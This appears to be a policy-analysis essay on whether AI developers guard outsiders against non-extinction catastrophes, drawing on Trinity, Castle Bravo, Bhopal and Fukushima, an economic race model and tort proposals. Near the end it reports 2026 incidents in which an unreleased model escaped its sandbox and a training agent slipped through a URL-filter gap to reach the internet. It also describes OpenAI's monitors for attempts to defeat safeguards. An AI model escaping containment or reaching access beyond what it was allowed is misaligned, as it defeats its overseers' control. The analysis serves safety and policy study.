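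Buck's account of Compton would be a rare example of a developer stating its private risk threshold for extinction, but it is unreliable. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition of the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. LA-602 compares the rates of energy production and loss, and gives no probability. The number has also changed in retelling, from Buck's three in a million to Horgan's one in three million.

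If Compton had such a limit, it was much stricter than self-interest required. The average American in 1945 ran a larger risk than that of dying in a road accident every week. The project's scientists also accepted far greater dangers to themselves. When explosive blocks for the bomb turned out to have air gaps, the chemist George Kistiakowsky spent most of a night drilling into the gaps with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. Groves and Oppenheimer watched the test from separate places so that one might survive an accident that killed the other, according to *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an official history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

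People who took such chances with their own lives probably had reasons beyond their own safety to worry about burning the atmosphere. Compton spoke of mankind rather than himself. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can take extinction seriously, but weaker evidence that it does so because its leaders fear their own deaths.

German scientists considered a similar danger. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a nuclear reaction would stop once it had started. In Speer's account, Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a burning planet, but joked that scientists might set the globe on fire one day and that he would not live to see it. Speer is not a reliable witness, and Hitler may only have been joking, but the remark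 fits the earlier point that a selfish leader has no reason to fear an extinction that comes after his death.

Ord credits the Americans with investigating Teller's idea but criticizes the conditions under which they did it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a second group of physicists could have worked on the problem separately, or that a "red team" could have made the best case for stopping. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for humanity whether the checks were good enough. A sole AI developer would also have difficulty getting external review, since there might be nobody outside it who knew enough to find its mistakes.

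### The people downwind of Trinity

A nuclear explosion throws up radioactive dust, called fallout, that can come down far away. Weeks before Trinity, the scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that fallout would land on nearby towns and force people to leave, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The Nuclear Museum recounts that when doctors raised the problem with Groves, he asked one of them whether he was a propagandist for the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. But Groves let them go ahead with a plan to monitor the fallout.

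One of his reasons was fear of lawsuits. OSTI credits that fear with the Army's decision to find and map everyone living within forty miles. The project also took these precautions:

- It chose a remote desert site, twenty miles from the nearest home outside it.
- It rehearsed with about 100 tons of TNT and some radioactive material, to see how the dust would spread.
- It kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation.
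- It sent monitors out in pairs to measure radiation along the roads.

It rained on the night of the Trinity test, and rain could have washed a great deal of fallout onto a small area. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the explosion from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning to make the neighbors safer. They gave up some secrecy by doing so, because more residents would be awake by then and might see the flash.

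The project's radiation limits for nearby residents were much looser than its advice to staff. The safety plan advised workers to accept no more than 5 roentgens, the unit of radiation then in use, in a single exposure. Oppenheimer approved evacuating residents only if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens. The comparison is not exact, because workers could be exposed more than once, but workers, unlike residents, could choose whether to go in.

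Three hours after the explosion, Magee measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about twenty miles from the tower. The doctors had set the threshold for evacuation at 15. Joseph Hoffman, the only person with authority to order an evacuation, measured 15 himself on a nearby road. He did not order one because the highest readings seemed to be in places where nobody lived. Live Science puts the current American limit for public areas at about 0.002 roentgen an hour, a ten-thousandth of Magee's reading.

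But the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, lived on a ranch about a mile from the canyon. The Army's survey had missed them. Doctors found them the next day and decided not to move them. Louis Hempelmann, who was in charge of radiation safety, later estimated that the family received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. His estimate leaves out any dust they breathed in or swallowed, although the doctors knew that rain had probably washed some into their drinking water. The National Security Archive says the project also overlooked girls at a nearby camp.

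Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test at least 150 miles from the nearest residents. Hempelmann said decades later, "We were just damn lucky."

After the Trinity test, the nearby air base announced that an ammunition dump had blown up. A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Trinity Test*, found that nobody had warned residents before the test or told them about health hazards afterward. The monitors had orders to keep signed, handwritten notes in case the government needed them in court.

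By the end of 1945 the government had bought 79 cattle, some with radiation burns, from local ranchers. Residents waited much longer for compensation. In 1990 Congress created a program to compensate people who became ill after living downwind of nuclear tests, but the program left out the Trinity area. Congress extended it to New Mexico in July 2025, eighty years after the explosion, with payments of $100,000 to long-term residents who had developed certain cancers.

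The harm was probably modest compared with what Warren had feared. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout might account for 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers, and 0.3 percent of all cancers, among people living in New Mexico in 1945. They considered the data too uncertain for firm conclusions. Trinity was a near miss, so it is better evidence of how a developer treats outsiders than of how much a sub-extinction catastrophe would harm them.

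### Comparing the two efforts fairly

The project put many more people to work on fallout than on ignition, so by that measure it did not neglect its neighbors. A few physicists calculated whether the atmosphere could ignite, while soldiers, doctors and monitors covered hundreds of square miles of desert.

The Manhattan Project required atmospheric ignition to be practically impossible, whereas fallout only had to stay below a level that would cause serious injury. This difference is not evidence of selfishness, because a planner who counted everyone's losses would also have been far stricter about ignition, which would have killed everyone.

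Ignorance explains part of what went wrong. In the months after the test, scientists took their wives, and sometimes their children, to see the crater. Hempelmann objected that people should enter the area only for scientific work, but the visits continued. The scientists evidently underestimated the danger to their own families as well as to strangers.

Nobody warned the ranchers before the Trinity test because a warning could have revealed the secret wartime project to an enemy. The scientists also thought the risk was small. Three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that even on the most extreme assumptions, no community would receive a serious dose of radiation.

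Neither excuse applies to what happened later. The test was no longer secret after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Officials could have told the Ratliffs what had landed on their ranch without revealing much about how to build a bomb, and the doctors were worried enough to keep visiting. Fear of legal claims is a likely reason for the officials' silence. The same fear had earlier helped get the fallout monitored, so it may have made the project more careful but less honest.

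### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. This time the United States had a serious rival, since the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb the previous August.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got about 15, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Ord explains that they assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it supplied more energy than the other. Newspaper reports from 1954, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave similar figures of four to six megatons expected and about fourteen produced.

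Ord thinks this mistake casts doubt on the earlier ignition calculation. The Los Alamos scientists had spent longer on Bravo and knew more about fusion by then, yet they overlooked an important reaction. He argues that the chance of a major error about ignition should have been below 1 percent, and he is not convinced that it was.

The comparison is only partly fair. A threefold error in the force of the Trinity bomb would not have mattered, because the bomb was at least many thousands of times too weak to ignite the air. It was more worrying that the scientists might have overlooked another way for the air to burn, a possibility that LA-602 mentions and does not rule out.

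Fallout from Bravo fell on more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The unexpected yield was one reason. Another was that the commanders went ahead even though forecasts in the hours before the test had shown the wind turning toward inhabited atolls. The United States had moved the people of Rongelap Atoll before tests of much smaller bombs in 1946, but it did not move them before Bravo in 1954.

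The servicemen on another atoll had all left within about 34 hours. The people on Rongelap waited about 50 hours, although their estimated dose of 175 roentgens was more than twice that of the servicemen. Part of the explanation is that the servicemen had a radiation meter and a radio, while the islanders depended on somebody else to notice that they were in danger.

The fallout also reached the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without admitting liability.

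A 1986 agreement created a $150 million fund to settle all of the Marshall Islanders' claims from 67 US nuclear tests and ended their right to sue in American courts. A tribunal later awarded them more than $2 billion, far more than the fund could pay. The US government says it has spent more than $600 million on the affected islands, including medical care and cleanup. The developer was a state with legal immunity, so it decided for itself how much of the damage to pay for.

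### Who paid for Bhopal and Fukushima

Industrial accidents give a better idea of how much of the loss a developer bears, because courts and governments eventually put figures on the damage. On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas over the surrounding neighborhoods. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant.

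The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. Amnesty International estimated more than 7,000 deaths within days and about 15,000 over the next twenty years. More than half a million people were injured. Several safety systems were out of use that night, including the refrigeration for the chemical. Union Carbide maintains that a worker sabotaged the tank.

India claimed $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Union Carbide paid about $425 million of that, and its Indian subsidiary paid the rest. Insurance covered a large part. The settlement came to a little over $800 before interest for each of the roughly 570,000 people who eventually received compensation. India's Supreme Court refused in 2023 to reopen the settlement. An Indian court convicted seven former local managers of negligence in 2010, but Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's former chairman, never stood trial.

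Union Carbide could have paid its victims far more. While the case was pending, it promised an Indian court that it would keep at least $3 billion in assets available. The victims received little because they were poor and far away and had to negotiate through a government that wanted a settlement.

The settlement also understates what the company's owners stood to lose. In the days after the leak, its shares lost about a quarter of their value, or roughly $1 billion, as investors guessed at the legal bill and the damage to the business. When the company announced the settlement four years later, the shares rose.

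The company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan could lose no more than it owned. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Fukushima Prefecture counts more than 2,300 deaths from the strain of evacuation and displacement after the disaster, though the nuclear accident did not cause all of them.

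In 2016 the government estimated the cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the reactors at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. It has since raised the figure to ¥23.4 trillion. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated the cost at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion.

Japanese law made the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit but required it to have only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover, about half of 1 percent of the 2016 estimate of ¥21.5 trillion. TEPCO was nominally responsible for about ¥16 trillion of that total, with most of the rest coming from other power companies, but its stock market value just before the accident was only about ¥3.4 trillion. The government lent it money, took majority control in 2012 and let it pay over several decades out of future earnings. Much of the bill has therefore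 passed to electricity customers and taxpayers.

The table compares each estimate of the harm with the cost to those responsible. For Fukushima, the cost shown is the most TEPCO's shareholders could have lost.

| Disaster | Estimate of the harm | Cost to those responsible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | $3.3 billion, India's claim | $470 million settlement | 14% |
| Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands | Over $2 billion, the tribunal's awards | $150 million fund | Under 8% |
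| Fukushima | ¥21.5 trillion, the government's 2016 estimate | Up to ¥3.4 trillion | Up to 16% |

These shares are rough because a legal claim, a tribunal's awards and a cleanup budget measure different things. Counting everything the United States says it has spent would raise the Marshall Islands share to as much as 30 percent, and using the highest private estimate for Fukushima would lower the Fukushima share to 4 percent.

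All of them are well above the 1 percent in the earlier example of a $100 trillion disaster, because these disasters were much smaller relative to the companies and governments that caused them. But TEPCO already lacked the assets to pay for all the damage, so if the damage had been ten times as great, the portion borne by its shareholders would have fallen to less than 2 percent.

The table also omits shares of the gain, which the equal-shares test requires. A nuclear plant's electricity benefits homes and factories as well as the company that sells it, so TEPCO's share of the gain may have been small too. If it was below 16 percent, the shareholders' loss was large enough to make the company as careful as a planner would be.

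Even the prospect of a ruinous loss may not deter a company that doubts the danger. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers received a calculation that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could strike the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood about 10 meters above sea level. Executives questioned the method and asked for further study, and the company had not built a new seawall when the tsunami struck in 2011. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could pay, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Courts also acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence.

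### The cases that nobody can study

Bhopal and Fukushima are famous because they went wrong. Many other companies have run dangerous plants near people's homes for decades without a disaster, and some of them were surely careful for their neighbors' sake. The two accidents help show who bears the losses after a disaster, but not how often companies neglect outsiders. Trinity and Bravo are also a small sample, both from one country's weapons program, and their designers were building something meant to kill.

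Hindsight distorts the evidence about extinction risks in the opposite direction. If a project had destroyed humanity, no historians would be left to describe its mistakes. Suppose the Trinity test had carried a 50 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. Everyone who lived to write about it would still find that the scientists had been right to go ahead. Humanity's survival so far is therefore poor evidence that developers are careful about extinction risks.

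Before they knew whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the Manhattan Project's physicists looked into the danger and reported it to their superiors. They did several calculations, but nobody outside the project checked them. We can't tell how cautious they were, because the results never gave them a reason to stop. If the calculations had shown a one-in-a-thousand chance of igniting the atmosphere, Groves and Compton would have had to choose between taking that risk and abandoning a project on which the country was spending nearly $2 billion.

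## Whether care about extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes

The Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but that work did not protect New Mexico's ranchers from fallout, which required separate precautions. If AI is similar, a developer can protect itself from extinction and still leave outsiders exposed to smaller catastrophes.

Some precautions might prevent both extinction and smaller AI catastrophes. A sealed test environment contains a model whether the model would otherwise kill everyone or only shut down a foreign port. A developer that built such an environment because its leaders feared for their own lives would also protect the port, even if no one at the developer had considered that risk.

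### One precaution for both dangers, or one for each

The share rule from the extended race model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. As before, a developer chooses an amount of risk x, the world's benefit is 2S√x, and each unit of x adds h to the chance of a disaster that costs the world L. Suppose that S is $10 trillion, that the developer's gain share is 10 percent, and that two disasters are possible:

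| | Chance with no precautions (h) | World's loss (L) | Developer's loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | $1,000 trillion | 10% |
| Smaller catastrophe | 80% | $100 trillion | 1% |

If one precaution covers both, a single x sets both chances. Each unit of x then costs the world 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100, or $280 trillion. The developer bears 10 percent of the first part and 1 percent of the second, which comes to $20.8 trillion. The planner chooses

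x = (10/280)² = 0.13%

and the developer chooses

x = (1/20.8)² = 0.23%

The developer takes about 1.8 times as much risk as the planner. Nearly all of its restraint comes from fear of extinction, since extinction accounts for $20 trillion of the $20.8 trillion.

Now suppose that each danger needs its own precaution, and that each kind of risk-taking brings its own benefit of 2S√x. For extinction, the planner's x is (10/200)² and the developer's is (1/20)², both 0.25 percent. For the smaller catastrophe, the planner's x is (10/80)², or 1.6 percent, while the developer's formula gives (1/0.8)², or 156 percent. Since x cannot exceed 100 percent, the developer takes no precautions against the smaller catastrophe.

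| | Extinction: planner | Extinction: developer | Smaller catastrophe: planner | Smaller catastrophe: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint precaution | 0.026% | 0.046% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| Separate precautions | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.25% | 80% |

If the same precaution reduces the risk of both extinction and smaller catastrophes, the developer's choice gives the world 88 percent of the net benefit that the planner's would. If each risk needs its own precaution, the world's expected loss is about $60 trillion, even though the developer takes the same precautions against extinction as the planner would.

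The result in the joint case depends on the developer's average loss share, weighted by the expected loss from each disaster. Here that average is 7.4 percent, not far below the gain share of 10 percent. It would be much lower if the developer bore little of the loss from extinction. Ten directors who counted only their own lives, for example, would bear far less than 10 percent of that loss. If the loss share were 1 percent for both disasters, the developer would take 100 times the planner's risk of each, and the joint precaution would not help outsiders at all.

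Extinction must also be likely enough to worry about. The next table keeps the joint precaution and varies only the chance of extinction without precautions.

| Chance of extinction with no precautions | Developer's risk compared with the planner's | Chance of the smaller catastrophe that the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 0.18% |
| 2% | 13 times | 10% |
| 0.2% | 67 times | 80% |

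A founder who dismisses extinction as science fiction is in something like the bottom row, whatever the truth is, and so are the outsiders.

Real precautions would probably overlap in part. Suppose the precaution against extinction also blocks half of the ways the smaller catastrophe could happen, while the other half need a separate precaution. The developer doesn't take that separate precaution at all, so the chance of the smaller catastrophe falls only from 80 to about 40 percent, whereas the planner would accept a chance of less than 3 percent.

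The developer also partly controls the amount of overlap. If a selfish developer's engineers found a cheaper safeguard that stopped only the failures that would kill them too, the developer would switch to it.

### Which failures of AI share safeguards

*The AI Risk Spectrum* divides AI risks by cause into misalignment, misuse and systemic effects, which correspond roughly to loss of control, deliberate use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and economic disruption. Dividing risks by cause is useful here because safeguards usually work on causes.

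Loss of control comes closest to the joint case. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that survivable and existential disasters would come from the same misalignment, and that a developer about to deploy cannot tell which it might cause. If so, no one can fix only the misalignment that would lead to an existential disaster.

OpenAI's safeguards are consistent with this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring to detect bad behavior, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed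 a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These safeguards apply whether the model would have gone on to kill everyone or only to damage one company's servers.

Care about extinction does not prevent every smaller catastrophe. An AI system that runs a power grid might black out a region through an ordinary mistake, even if it had no tendency to resist its operators. Preventing such a mistake takes long testing on that particular grid, and fear of extinction gives a developer little reason to pay for it.

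Work to prevent misalignment only partly protects against misuse. Some of it doesn't help, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants would also do what a terrorist wants. The developer must also teach the model to refuse certain users, check who its customers are and block dangerous requests. But testing for dangerous abilities helps with both problems, and so does protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Thieves who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, and the developer couldn't switch off their copy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats misuse and misalignment together at the stage when outside customers get access.

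The developer's incentive to prevent misuse also depends on the type of attack. An engineered virus could infect the developer's own leaders, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it even if it would not kill everyone. They have much less reason to fear a cyberattack on a distant country's banks.

Precautions against extinction hardly overlap with precautions against economic disruption. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that systemic risks such as mass unemployment do not require any AI system to behave badly. Alignment might even bring such disruption sooner, because a firm will replace more accountants with a system it trusts to get the figures right. The remedies for disruption, such as taxes, retraining and gradual adoption, do nothing about a rogue AI.

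Slowing down is the only precaution that covers all three. A developer that delayed a model by a year for fear of extinction would give workers, banks and health agencies a year to prepare. But once the danger to itself had passed, it would have no selfish reason to wait longer, even though the accountants might still need ten years to prepare.

### Weil's extra damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use the overlap in the opposite direction, by charging developers for enormous risks when they cause small harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes after which nobody could collect compensation. He therefore proposes punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when a developer causes a harm that courts can handle and that is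 linked to an uninsurable risk.

A hypothetical developer runs a 0.01 percent yearly risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The same weakness in its systems causes two small accidents a year, each doing $50 million of damage. If a court added $5 billion in extra damages to the compensation for each accident, the developer would pay for the whole expected loss while it was still solvent. Halving both risks would save the developer $5 billion a year in extra damages.

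But suppose the developer could halve the accidents with a cheap filter that had no effect on the catastrophe. It would save the same $5 billion, and the world's expected loss would still be $10 billion. Weil's condition is meant to deal with this. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and the discussion below it, Weil explains that extra damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precaution against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Otherwise, he concedes, companies might "eliminate warning shots" without doing much about the catastrophe. He wants the formula to put heavy weight on how much reducing one risk reduces the other.

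The joint-precaution condition applies again here, this time to small and large accidents. It may be easier to satisfy in this case because the two accidents can be of the same type. Precautions that keep AI agents out of one hospital's computers have a fair chance of keeping them out of the computers of a whole country's hospitals. The proposal could therefore protect outsiders from cyber disasters that the developer's leaders have no personal reason to fear.

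Weil's approach works only if a small harm comes first and someone can sue over it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI usually can't sue. Weil also accepts that the threat of liability would be weak if the people in charge expected few near misses before a catastrophe. Partly for that reason, he would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or deploying it. According to Harvard College's (2026) notice for a talk by Weil that February, he still favors both measures, along with strict liability.

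American law would have to change, because courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks judges could make these changes but that legislatures are more likely to. Legislation would also warn developers in advance, whereas courts must wait for a case.

### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

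A warning shot is a disaster that people survive and that persuades them to prevent a worse one. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and a group that uses freely available models to make a new pathogen.

Tan predicts that such events alone will not slow a race, because the shared loss, D, cancels out of each country's choice, however large it is. A warning shot could even lead a country that trusts its own AI more than its rival's to race faster. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to lead to liability or prize-sharing, because these change the payoffs.

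The prediction assumes that people learn only how bad a catastrophe would be, but they might also learn that their AI is less safe than they thought. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two countries, the chance that AI works safely falls from 80 to 50 percent for both. Under Tan's formula, the smallest prize worth racing for then rises from $1.25 trillion to $2 trillion, because the winner is less likely to collect. For a country without a rival, which also counts its own loss, the minimum prize would rise far more, from $3.75 trillion to $12 trillion with D at $10 trillion. If outsiders bore the whole loss, its minimum would be no higher than a racing country's.

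So warning shots should most influence a sole developer that would itself suffer in the disaster they warn of. No such developer exists to test this on, but OpenAI had two warnings in 2026, when it had close rivals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first warning was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the slowdown that followed to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities piece by piece. It also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

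On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. That is a lot for a company so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reported in September.

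The second warning came on September 20, when an AI agent practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet found a gap in the filter on website addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with internet access blocked.

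These pauses are some evidence against a strong version of Tan's claim. A company in a close race twice stopped important work after incidents that fell far short of catastrophe, and it did so without a new liability law or a deal to share the prize.

The pauses are less of a problem for the model itself, which describes a final decision to deploy, where whoever is first gets nearly everything. A two-week pause in training risks much less than that, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. OpenAI also had a private reason to pause, because it faces the lawsuits and embarrassment when its own AI model gains access it shouldn't have. Tan's theory predicts that a loss borne only by the developer that caused it will deter that developer. The pauses slowed only one company, so they show that a near miss can make a developer more careful, but not that it can slow a race.

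A developer can learn only part of the lesson from a warning. In August OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that no single failure would let a model reach the internet without permission. A month later an agent reached it through a gap in a filter. Blocking access altogether is a broader fix than closing the gap, and it protects outsiders from any kind of escaped model. But it may also end near misses of this kind, so OpenAI would need another way to discover whether later models would still try to get out if they could. This is close to the problem Weil worries about.

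Some of the effects outlasted the pauses. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. The same month, OpenAI promised to seek global standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, which is still far short of rivals adopting binding rules. If rivals did adopt such rules because of these incidents, the warnings would have worked much as Tan's exception allows, by changing the rules of the race.

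Developers can also slow down without an incident alarming them first, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. Its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Both precautions guard against large and small disasters. Part of OpenAI's caution might likewise have come without the incidents, since its evidence about Astra's hacking ability was also a warning and involved no victim.

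These cases all concern escape, hacking or theft, where safeguards against extinction overlap most with those against smaller catastrophes, so they don't show how a developer would respond to early signs of mass unemployment.

### How likely each kind is

The newest large survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers lesser catastrophes much more than extinction. In late 2025 it asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years. There were three rounds, and the experts could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

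The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave the highest chance, 21.5 percent, to dangerous capabilities, which include deception and cyberattack. They gave competitive dynamics, meaning the race itself, 16.6 percent. These chances cannot be added up because they overlap, since a race could lead someone to release a dangerous system.

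The survey's top category has no upper limit, so it includes extinction. Its lower limit is low enough that the Fukushima accident would have qualified on cost alone.

Saeri and colleagues take separate forecasts for the two kinds of catastrophe from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Its AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 12 percent that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38 and 2.13 percent. Both groups' figures imply that a catastrophe short of extinction was roughly three to five times as likely as extinction. The four-to-one ratio in the share-rule example is in that range, but forecasts that old are mainly of historical interest.

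Combining old and new figures gives a very wide range. Spread evenly over the century, the experts' 3 percent comes to about 0.2 percent every five years, a hundredth of the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, so he would presumably say at least 5 percent for five years, about a quarter of the survey's figure.

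The number of deaths matters as much as the odds. At $10 million per life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion and everyone's death costs $80,000 trillion. Even if the smaller disaster were a hundred times as likely, extinction would make up almost 99 percent of the expected loss. A developer whose share of the gain equals its share of the loss from extinction would then choose a joint precaution almost as the planner would. But if the smaller disaster killed a tenth of humanity at the same odds, extinction would make up only 9 percent of the expected loss, and concern about extinction would be a much poorer guide to how much precaution to take.

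Where precautions are separate, outsiders get no such protection, however the odds compare. The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks. Five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralization of power

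Precautions against extinction would help with the first two but do little about the other three, which well-behaved AI systems could also cause. A sole developer would itself be an example of centralized power.

The experts thought AI's users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks overall, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues blame this mismatch for misaligned incentives.
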